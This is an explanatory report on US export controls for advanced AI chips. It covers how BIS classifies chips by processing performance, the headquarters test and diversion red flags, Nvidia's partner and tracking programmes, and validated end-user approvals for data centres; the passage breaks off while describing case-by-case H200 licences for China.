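# Trusted partner networks and localised sourcing under AI chip export controls

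## What the chip controls restrict and what they are meant to achieve

The United States restricts foreign sales of the processors used to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. China has been the main target since the first chip controls of October 2022, but the rules now also cover buyers and data-centre operators in many other countries, because a chip lawfully exported to one country can end up serving a user in another.

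Companies outside the United States still want advanced chips, and many get them through trusted partners. These are companies that a government or chip supplier has vetted and allows to receive or host the chips on easier terms. A trusted partner network is a group of these companies, typically chip suppliers, server makers, data-centre operators and cloud providers, that supply one another and their customers on those terms.

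Localised sourcing can mean that a company gets chips or computing power from a supplier in the country where it will use them, as when a Malaysian bank rents US-designed chips in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. It can also mean that a company replaces restricted imports with domestic chips, as when a Chinese company buys Chinese-designed processors. The bank remains a customer for US technology but the Chinese company does not, so the term can describe either a success for US policy or a way around it.

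### Which chips count as advanced

The EAR assign each controlled product a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, computers that contain them under 4A090, and various other products that contain them under entries ending in z. BIS calls the whole group advanced computing items. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that its licensing guidance for the chips applies equally to products that contain them, so a chip remains controlled when it is mounted in a server.

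The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The industry counts one step as two operations; hence the 2. Anyone with a datasheet can therefore take the advertised operations per second, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length, meaning the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication.

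Nvidia rates its H200, a widely used data-centre chip, at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 990 × 16, or about 15,840. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. Where the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts. Manufacturers also advertise a faster rate for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip many of the zeros, but BIS uses the rate for dense ones. Licence applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in an order, according to the EAR text that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026, so a server with eight H200s comes to about 126,700.

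Under the October 2023 thresholds, the strictest class, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A chip reaches that figure with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The class also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. BIS calculates performance density by dividing the TPP by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuitry in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 therefore meets the density threshold if that area is about 270 square millimetres or less. The next class down, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside 3A090 unless their TPP is at least 4,800.

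### Who needs a licence

BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* tells companies to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. An item may still need a licence because of its user or use, even if its destination alone does not require one.

The tightest rules apply to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, counted 22 in October 2023. The chip rules treat Macau the same way, and Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. BIS reviews most applications for these destinations under a presumption of denial. The October 2023 rule also required licences for countries that BIS lists over national security or missile proliferation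 concerns, unless they were also on its lists of partner countries, but with a presumption of approval. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, which is the movement of controlled chips to an unauthorised user, place or purpose.

Rules based on location alone would let a Chinese company open a subsidiary in Singapore and buy chips there. The headquarters test is meant to prevent this. It treats a buyer as Chinese, wherever it operates, if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and it works the same way for the other D:5 countries and Macau. BIS introduced the test in the October 2023 rule, effective November 17 of that year. BIS said it was worried that companies from these countries would set up "cloud or data servers in other countries" and continue training AI models there. Exporters therefore can't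 rely on a customer's address. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* advises that they must trace the customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent before shipping.

The test applies to whoever receives the chips. A Chinese company that rents chips from a non-Chinese operator abroad receives no hardware, and BIS did not write a specific control for that case until November 2026.

In early 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to ship certain chips from the United States to China, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. It covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, including the H200. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a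 better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia.

### What happens after the first sale

The EAR still apply to a chip after delivery. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, so a distributor in Singapore that sends servers on to Thailand is reexporting them. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within one foreign country, so a server can be transferred without leaving its rack if its owner puts it to a new use. Either step can require its own licence. BIS adds that an item of US origin remains under the EAR however many times it is resold. The EAR also cover many chips that foreign factories make with US technology or software.

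Some of these duties apply only where the supplier has "knowledge" of the forbidden user or use. The headquarters test included this condition in 2023, and the November 2026 control on data centres does too. BIS defines knowledge more broadly than everyday speech does, covering both positive knowledge that something is the case or is substantially certain to happen and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS infers such awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, explains that the standard targets wilful blindness. US anti-bribery law has used it since 1988 and the EAR since 1996.

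If a reseller founded three months ago, with no data centre of its own, orders 2,000 servers and asks for the invoices to go to Shenzhen, a supplier that ships without asking questions will struggle to claim ignorance later. A supplier that asked, checked the answers and was deceived by good forgeries is in a much stronger position. Most real cases fall between these two, and the definition sets no numerical threshold for "high probability". Partner networks therefore depend heavily on know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier examines who its customers are, who owns them and what they will do with the product.

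### How the rules developed

The first chip controls took effect in October 2022 under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They required licences for advanced computing items going to China, mostly under a presumption of denial. The October 2023 rule replaced the technical thresholds, widened the list of countries and added the headquarters test.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to every country, with exceptions and approval schemes for vetted buyers. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Earlier that month, under the Trump administration and amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

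The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Because it had moved the headquarters test for the strongest chips into its own worldwide licence requirement, exporters began to ask whether the pause in enforcement also covered the test. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, 2026, stated that the pause had never covered the test, because the test was older than the Diffusion Rule. Greenberg Traurig describes industry-wide confusion that may have led companies into inadvertent violations. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the guidance appeared just after the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notices to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required. The guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using chips they already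 had, but BIS did not define the term.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule and set new limits on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network by a customer who does not possess them. Morrison Foerster notes that it kept one important part of the Diffusion Rule, the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips. BIS documents from this period use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of the earlier "AI" because an executive order changed the term.

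### What the controls are for

In the 2022 rule, BIS described the original aim in military terms. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens. BIS wanted to restrict China's access to the chips for those purposes. The controls cover the whole country, not just its armed forces, partly because of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's effort to remove barriers between civilian industry and defence. BIS said this made it harder to tell which items were meant for forbidden uses. It made that argument about chipmaking, but the argument also applies easily to the chips themselves. By late 2026, AI models had become the central concern. The November rule is meant to make it harder for companies from embargoed countries to use US chips "to train advanced SI models",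 and BIS lists cyber-espionage and disinformation alongside weapons among the dangers.

However, the January 2026 rule now allows sales to China case by case. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau stay at or below half of what customers in the United States receive. BIS said the conditions are partly meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which is a more modest goal than keeping advanced chips out.

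Preventing diversion matters even for sales the rules permit. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS argued that sending advanced models, or the means to produce them, to any foreign destination raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where no licence was needed.

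The controls are also supposed to allow US technology to spread, an aim that is in tension with the other two. The Diffusion Rule held that the world could not enjoy the full benefits of AI unless vetted foreign companies could obtain large quantities of chips or advanced models, and that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead. The Trump administration kept this aim when it abandoned the rule. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, promising in May 2025 a strategy of working with "trusted foreign countries around the world" while keeping the technology from adversaries. When BIS (2026) announced the remote access rule, it again said it was committed to the global adoption of US technology for "legitimate commercial purposes". But somebody has to keep track of every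 chip exported for this purpose, and trusted partner arrangements are an attempt to give that job to companies with a reason to do it properly.

Whether they succeed comes down to four questions:

1. Do the chips stay where the US government allowed them to go?
2. Who uses the computing power?
3. Does the restricted country's total computing power fall?
4. Do permitted customers get supplied?

An arrangement can serve one of these aims well and another badly. For example, a Chinese AI company could rent an entire Malaysian data centre while every chip stays at the location listed in its export papers, so an inspector who counted the servers would find nothing wrong.

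The controls' effect on China's total computing power is the difference between that total and what it would have been without them. The total can grow every year and still be well below that level. Smuggled chips, rented chips, licensed imports and Chinese-made chips all count towards the total, so a blocked shipment lowers it only to the extent that the buyer cannot replace the chips from another source. Any test of the controls must also include supply to permitted customers, because a government could stop diversion from foreign data centres by refusing every export licence, but it would then have given up on spreading its technology.

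## How chips and computing power reach a user through partners

An order for AI servers usually passes through several companies before anyone uses the chips. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company wants 2,000 H200s, which would arrive as 250 servers with eight chips each.

Nvidia designs the H200, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. Nvidia sells the chips, usually mounted on boards of eight, to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. It often knows the final buyer of a large order, because large customers tend to negotiate supply directly with Nvidia. On smaller orders, it may know only what the server maker or a distributor reports. The EAR apply even if the chips travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States.

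The server maker adds processors, memory and networking and tests the machines. Whichever company ships them to Malaysia needs a licence under the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster describes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent, as long as the supplier reports the transaction. A US cloud company could therefore generally install the same 250 servers in a neighbouring building without a licence.

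Many orders go through a distributor, which holds stock, gives credit and handles customs and warranties. A distributor may buy servers before it has a customer for them, so the export papers can't always name the eventual user. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends that suppliers ask every buyer whether it will use the items, stock them or resell them, and ask resellers for the next customer's name and address. A distributor that reexports the servers takes on the licensing duties for that step.

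The servers end up in a data centre, and the company that owns the building often does not own the machines. It rents space, power and cooling to the cloud company. Its staff can count the servers and would notice if they were removed, but they generally know only their tenant, not the tenant's customers. BIS advises suppliers to get a written statement from the data centre that the named user is allowed to operate there and that the site can run the equipment. It also recommends visiting the site or hiring an independent auditor. These checks would expose a buyer that gave the address of a data centre where it had no contract, but they would not show who was going to log in to the servers.

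The cloud operator, which BIS calls an infrastructure-as-a-service provider, owns or leases the servers and rents out their computing power. It knows who pays and how much capacity each account uses, but if it rents out whole servers, it usually can see little of what customers run on them. Some operators sell blocks of capacity to resellers, which divide them up and sell them under their own names. If a Chinese company rents through a reseller in Singapore, the operator's records may show only a Singaporean customer.

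Using a chip over a network does not count as exporting it, so BIS regulates remote users mainly through duties on the companies that supply the hardware. The exporter has to apply for the licence, but it may be three or four contracts away from the only company that knows who the user is.

### What Nvidia's partner programmes certify

Chip suppliers run their own partner programmes, and Nvidia's is the most important for AI chips. The Nvidia Partner Network includes resellers, distributors and system builders, and cloud companies can become Nvidia Cloud Partners. Membership has traditionally reflected technical and commercial standing, such as trained staff, sales and the ability to build data centres to Nvidia's designs. Nvidia and its partners had to comply with the EAR on every sale, but membership did not certify that a partner had checked its customers.

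Nvidia appears to have made export compliance a formal condition of partner membership only in late 2026, and at first only in Southeast Asia. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, November 6), citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies there must now register with Fleet Intelligence to become official partners. Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The software can help show that a server is still in Johor, but not who is renting it.

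The case of Megaspeed suggests that the older partner status guaranteed little. Nvidia had made the company a partner (YAC News, 2026, *Jensen Huang quits Nvidia as smuggling and espionage inquiries widen*), and the US is now investigating whether it smuggled chips into China (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, but a supplier that had relied only on partner status would have had no other evidence to offer.

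Nvidia has also begun to influence whom its partners serve. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covered a report that some cloud providers could lease chips only to customers Nvidia had approved. In November, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* account, citing five people, that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly conveyed the requirement orally, and only for new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

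This cap is a weak safeguard. It limits the Chinese share of a partner's business, whereas the BIS rule that followed two weeks later limits the amount of computing power. A large operator could stay within Nvidia's 49% limit and still supply Chinese companies with far more computing power than BIS allows without a licence. Because the cap is unwritten, it is also hard to audit, and a partner accused of breaking it could plausibly claim to have understood it differently.

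Nvidia made the clearest commitments on November 30, when it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are companies that mainly buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery and apply the new remote access rules worldwide.

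The same day, Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cited a report by *The Information* that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and each customer's capacity needs, before allocating them chips. These lists would give Nvidia the information it most lacks. But Nvidia can reportedly also take chips back if a data centre runs late, which has more to do with rationing scarce products than with export law. Nvidia has not published these terms, so it is unclear whether it checks the listed customers for Chinese parent companies or only uses the lists to forecast demand.

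### Why companies buy and host locally

Most companies that buy through a local supplier have ordinary reasons. Banks, hospitals and government agencies may have to keep certain records on servers inside the country. A local supplier can also import the equipment, pay the taxes, sign contracts under local law and bid for public work that is closed to foreign companies.

Distance also matters for some uses. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal between Kuala Lumpur and the eastern United States, some 15,000 kilometres away, needs at least 150 milliseconds for the round trip. That delay is negligible in a three-week training run, but a voice assistant that has to query a model several times before answering will feel slow.

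Governments often say they want sovereignty, meaning that their own courts and regulators should have authority over the computers that run important services. Hosting those computers at home gives them some of that authority, but the chips remain subject to US law, and a country that depends on US chips will need US permission, or at least US tolerance, to replace them.

Licensing used to be another reason. Until November 2026, a genuinely Malaysian company could generally receive advanced chips in Malaysia without a licence, because BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Local subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence under the headquarters test.

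International Computer Concepts, a reseller based in Northbrook, Illinois, is an ordinary example. According to Martin, the company won an award in Nvidia's partner network and set up a hub in Malaysia after building a customer base in the region. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, said that its customers there had passed background and know-your-customer checks but now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". The exclusion for US companies doesn't help them, because it depends on where the buyer has its headquarters, not where the seller does. Rudometkin supported measures against smugglers but worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved.

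Local suppliers must also comply with local export law. Baker Botts' *U.S. AI Chip Policy* explains that since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. A distributor in Penang sending servers to Thailand may need permission from both the Malaysian and US governments. Malaysia's permit covers chips that leave or pass through the country, so it does not restrict foreign customers who use chips in Malaysia remotely.

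### BIS's red flags for data centres and cloud providers

BIS published its guidance on diversion on May 13, 2025. It lists eleven red flags, or warning signs that a supplier should look into before shipping.

Several red flags concern the buyer's history. BIS considers it suspicious if a customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or if its purchases rose sharply afterwards. Others concern the buyer's premises: a home address on an order too large for personal use, an office shared with a company on a US restricted-party list, or a stated user whose address turns out to be a law office or virtual office. BIS also warns about companies with almost no presence online, companies whose English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language, and freight forwarders or mail centres named as the final recipient of large orders. It is also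 a red flag if the installation address is unknown or the customer won't identify its ultimate parent.

Two red flags are specific to companies that host and rent out chips. The first is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. A server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the 250 servers in the Malaysian order would need about 2.5 megawatts before cooling. If the named site can supply only 500 kilowatts, most of the servers are probably going somewhere else. The second is a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

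BIS asks for more scrutiny of data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers, because they could offer enough computing power to train large models for customers in embargoed countries. Ten megawatts can run about 1,000 eight-chip H200 servers, or 8,000 chips. The threshold does not prohibit anything, and a single customer can rent several smaller data centres that each fall below it.

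A single red flag proves little. Many genuine AI cloud companies would fail the first test because they did not exist in October 2022. The flags are more useful in combination, especially when a supplier can check them against something the buyer does not control, such as the power contract or the company register. Most of the documents on BIS's list come from the buyer, and a determined smuggler can forge or sign all of these: a business licence, a certificate of end use, a statement about its headquarters, and a promise to follow the EAR and pass the same duties on to its own customers.

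BIS also recommended more in the guidance than it said the law required. It stated that supplying chips to a cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew that the provider would use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer, for example, would not meet the condition about the model's use. Yet BIS suggested that cloud providers attest that they were not giving Chinese-headquartered companies access to train AI models for any purpose. A supplier that insisted on this attestation went further than the licence requirement, but one that didn't had to judge whether a Chinese customer's model had military uses.

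BIS applied the same logic to chips already in a data centre, where a change of use can count as an in-country transfer, and to US persons who support such training. An American engineer at a Malaysian cloud company could need a licence for the work despite exporting nothing. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* reads "for or on behalf of" in the guidance as also covering indirect service. On that reading, the guidance would still apply if a reseller stood between the operator and the Chinese customer. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* notes that earlier rules and guidance mentioned only US cloud providers, while this document named foreign ones.

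### Who is liable when a partner diverts chips

A supplier does not automatically commit an offence by selling to a company that later diverts the chips. If the Malaysian cloud company passed every reasonable check and then secretly sent its servers to Shenzhen, the cloud company made the unlawful reexport. The supplier becomes liable if it had "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, that this would happen. BIS tells companies not to "self-blind", which means avoiding questions whose answers might require them to apply for a licence. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* links the red flags to this knowledge standard. A supplier can hardly claim that it did not know what the warning signs meant once BIS has published a list of them.

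Some violations do not require knowledge. A company that ships chips without a licence that the destination requires has broken the rules even if it misread them, and BIS can impose a civil penalty. Criminal liability requires wilful conduct. As enacted in 2018, the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, sets the maximum criminal penalty at a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. If the 250 servers cost $75 million, the civil penalty could reach $150 million.

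Companies further down the chain face a different danger under General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids buying, selling, storing, using, financing or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A data centre operator that learns that a distributor obtained its servers unlawfully may therefore need permission from BIS to run, repair or sell them, even though it had no part in the original offence. A bank that lent against the servers could be unable to sell its collateral.

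BIS can also give companies this knowledge by publishing it. On the day it issued the diversion guidance, BIS warned that certain Chinese-designed chips were probably made in violation of the EAR. Morrison Foerster wrote that this "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". Freshfields' *BIS guidance targets PRC advanced computing integrated circuits* concluded that companies effectively needed a licence for any use of these chips.

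The May 2026 guidance lets bona fide operators keep running chips they already had, but only until further notice. Greenberg Traurig notes that BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which may mean the agency expects them to review past sales.

A foreign data-centre operator may have more to fear from the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, than from a fine. BIS can list a foreign company for acting against US national security interests even if it has broken no US rule. BIS specifically mentioned companies that train models with possible weapons or military-intelligence uses for customers from embargoed countries. Crowell's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares such a listing to a "secondary sanction", which penalises foreigners for dealings outside US jurisdiction.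 An operator that depends on Nvidia for new chips and spare parts would struggle to survive a listing, so BIS has leverage even over companies it could never bring before a US court.

### Ownership checks and the suspended affiliates rule

Suppliers also have to know whether the buyer is on the Entity List or another restricted-party list. This gives them a reason to examine ownership beyond the headquarters test, because companies on these lists can own subsidiaries that appear on none of them.

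BIS tried to deal with such subsidiaries through its Affiliates Rule in September 2025. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes the rule as modelled on the Treasury Department's 50% rule for economic sanctions. The Affiliates Rule would extend export restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more, individually or together, by companies on the Entity List, the list of military end users or certain sanctions lists.

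The calculation starts again at each level of ownership. Kharon, a compliance-data company, gives an example in which two listed companies own 35% and 15% of Company C, which makes C restricted. If C then owns half of Company D, D is restricted too, although the two listed companies' combined economic stake in D is 25%. The rule does not cover a company that a listed party controls without owning half of it, but BIS treats a large minority stake as a red flag. A supplier that knows of a listed owner but cannot establish the percentage it owns would have to get a licence before going ahead.

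The United States suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Until then, a listed company's unlisted subsidiary is not restricted merely because of who owns it. Supplying one is still risky because, according to Kharon, BIS's position is that using a subsidiary as an agent, front or shell for a listed parent would probably violate the controls.

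The suspension matters less for advanced chips than for most other goods, since the headquarters test already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But that test can miss companies with mixed ownership. If two listed Chinese companies each own 25% of a Singaporean data-centre business and local investors own the rest, the Affiliates Rule would restrict the business, but it may well have no ultimate parent in China. A careful supplier would look for such stakes now, because servers ordered in December could easily be due for delivery after January 10.

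### What contracts can and cannot protect

Suppliers use contracts to extend their checks to companies they never deal with directly. BIS recommends that customers agree to comply with the EAR and impose the same duties on their own customers. A well-drafted contract might also require approval before the servers move, ban resale of computing power to undisclosed customers, and let the supplier inspect records and end support if the buyer refuses. Each party then has a right to information about the next one, provided that every contract in the chain includes these terms.

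A supplier that is liable to the government cannot transfer that liability to the buyer by contract. A signed promise from the buyer is no excuse for ignoring obvious warnings, and it may show that the supplier knew about the risk. An indemnity, where the buyer agrees to cover the supplier's losses, is worth only as much as the buyer's assets, and a shell company set up to divert 250 servers will have few left by the time the supplier makes a claim.

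Buyers need protection as well. The Malaysian cloud company may have leased a building and signed up customers before it learns whether its supplier will get a licence. Its contract should settle who pays if BIS refuses or takes six months to decide, and what happens to the deposit. Governments can reduce this uncertainty by approving a buyer or a data centre before the buyer places an order.

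## How the US government approves data centres and buyers in advance

An ordinary export licence covers one supplier's shipments to one buyer, and the supplier has to apply again to send more than it allows. Under a validated end user (VEU) authorisation, BIS examines the buyer once, adds it to a public list and lets exporters ship eligible items to it without separate licences. BIS created the scheme in 2007 for civilian businesses in China and soon added India. In October 2024 it extended the scheme to data centres (Federal Register, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024).

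The October 2023 licence requirement for chips bound for countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam created a need for advance approval of data centres, because a large data centre there might buy from many suppliers over several years. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS expected the new version of its Validated End User programme to reduce the licensing burden, because exporters could ship under one general authorisation instead of many individual licences.

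### What a data centre had to show

A data-centre company could apply for Data Center VEU status itself, or an exporter could apply on its behalf. The site could be in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except the embargoed countries of Group D:5. Malaysia did not qualify at the time, only because chips going there did not need a licence. Approval covered nearly all the controlled equipment a data centre needs, so an operator would not have to wait months for networking gear after its chips arrived. BIS excluded military items and anything it controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

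The applicant had to tell BIS who owned it and list its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented this. It also had to disclose any business or corporate ties to organisations on US restricted-party lists.

For each site, the applicant described how it guarded and monitored the servers and controlled physical and network access to them. It also submitted plans for logging activity, vetting staff, and investigating and reporting incidents. A cloud provider had to explain how it set up its customers' accounts and verified who was using them. A separate technology control plan had to state how much computing power each type of use required, so an operator that asked for 20,000 chips to run a customer-service chatbot for one regional bank would have struggled to justify the request.

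In its introduction to the rule, BIS asked for a supply-chain plan to keep out "prohibited" technology and vendors, but the binding text required a plan to keep out all equipment of Chinese origin and all Chinese vendors. Read literally, the binding text would exclude Chinese-made power supplies and cooling parts as well as Huawei switches, and few data centres anywhere could have met it without replacing some equipment.

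### How the departments reviewed applications

Applications went to the End-User Review Committee, on which the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State sit. Approving a company takes a unanimous vote, so any one department could block an applicant. Removing an approved company takes only a majority, which is three of the four departments.

The committee considered the applicant's export compliance record, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent chip diversion and the misuse of computing power. It could also ask for a site visit before deciding.

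The host government also had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and used securely, though BIS did not specify what the assurances should contain. The committee looked at the country's own export controls as well. A well-run company could therefore fail because the host government had weak export controls or was on poor terms with Washington. The requirement also gave US officials a reason to discuss those controls with a government that wanted a large data centre.

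If the committee approved the application, BIS sent a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions. The conditions could include security measures, inspections by US officials, and a ban on access by people working for companies of concern. BIS also suggested a limit on how much computing power the operator could provide to companies or countries of concern. BIS could obtain such a limit through the voluntary scheme before it imposed one on other operators in November 2026.

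A refusal did not create a new licence requirement or stop the company from receiving chips under ordinary licences, so applying had few drawbacks apart from the time it took and the need to disclose customers.

### What the operator had to do after approval

Before the first shipment, each exporter had to obtain a certificate from the operator covering the operator's use of the equipment and compliance with the scheme. Exporters also had to tell the operator in writing what they were shipping under the authorisation, so that both sides had matching records.

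The operator could use the equipment only at its own facility in an approved location. It could move servers to another of its approved sites in the same country, but it needed separate permission to send them abroad. It could not transfer them to another company under the authorisation, even one in the same building. The older VEU scheme also allowed companies to use equipment in facilities they effectively controlled, but BIS left this wording out of the data-centre version. A cloud company renting space in someone else's building would have been wise to ask BIS whether the site counted as its own.

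Operators had to report twice a year on their inventory, when each item had arrived and who had received it, how they were using their computing power, and who their customers were and how much they used. Reports for January to June were due on July 15 and reports for July to December on January 15, so a customer that signed up on January 2 might not appear in a report for more than six months. Operators also had to tell BIS promptly about material changes to the information in their applications, but the rule did not specify whether a new customer was a material change. US officials could examine the records on site, but how often depended on BIS's limited inspection capacity.

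The VEU conditions on an item would also lapse if BIS removed the licence requirement for that item at that location. BIS could still review the old records and penalise earlier violations, but a limit on Chinese customers that existed only as a VEU condition would end.

BIS does not appear to have published a count of approved data centres. When it introduced the scheme, it expected only ten applications, so it was planning for a small group of large operators.

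### The universal and national versions

Three months later, the Diffusion Rule divided Data Center VEU status into two types. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that universal status let companies from the United States and certain allied or partner countries build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries with one authorisation. National status was open to companies headquartered in any country not under an embargo, but only for specified locations. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a government notice to exporters, describes universal status as for data centres that own their computing capacity, which seems to exclude a landlord whose tenants own the servers.

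An operator with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in the United States and the listed allied or partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. An operator with 100,000 identical chips, for example, had to keep at least 75,000 in the first group of countries. It could put the other 25,000 elsewhere, but would need at least four countries to stay within the limit of 7,000 in each. A US-headquartered operator also had to keep half of its chips, or 50,000, in the United States.

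These shares favoured companies that were already large. An operator needed about 286,000 chips worldwide to put 20,000 of them, or 7%, in a single country outside the allied group. Amazon or Microsoft could build a large site in such a country, but a specialist cloud company with 50,000 chips could install only 3,500 there. The rule measured computing power rather than the number of chips, so a chip with twice the TPP counted double.

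National VEU status limited how many chips a company could buy. The White House said in January 2025 that an approved company could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, whereas buyers without VEU status shared an allocation of about 50,000 per country. BIS kept the two allocations separate, so one approved company could bring in more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in its country together. This gave companies a strong reason to apply, but it also meant that approving the wrong company could do far more damage than wrongly allowing a single sale.

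BIS prepared to run the system. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* announced separate codes that exporters would enter in the government's electronic filing system for shipments to each type of approved company. But BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the shares and quotas were not properly tested.

It is unclear how much of the VEU scheme for data centres survived the November 2026 rule. In the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) writes in one passage that BIS removed the whole framework for data centres, and in others that it removed only the caps. The October 2024 scheme was older than the Diffusion Rule, so BIS may have repealed the universal and national versions and restored the original, or it may have removed all three. Suppliers to the Malaysian cloud company that wants 250 servers now need licences, so Malaysian sites would qualify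 under the original scheme if its terms still apply. The company should check the current wording of § 748.15 of the EAR before it bases a business plan on the scheme.

### Case-by-case licences for H200s sold to China

For sales to China, BIS approves individual transactions instead of giving buyers a lasting status. The case-by-case review it introduced in January 2026 covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Exporters must supply much of the information that a data centre had to provide for VEU status, and evidence that the sale will not leave American customers short of chips.

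Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 H200s. The chips are made in Taiwan, but Nvidia cannot use the new policy to ship them straight to Shanghai, because the policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to shipments from other countries. The chips therefore have to enter the United States, where an independent laboratory selects and tests a sample from each shipment.

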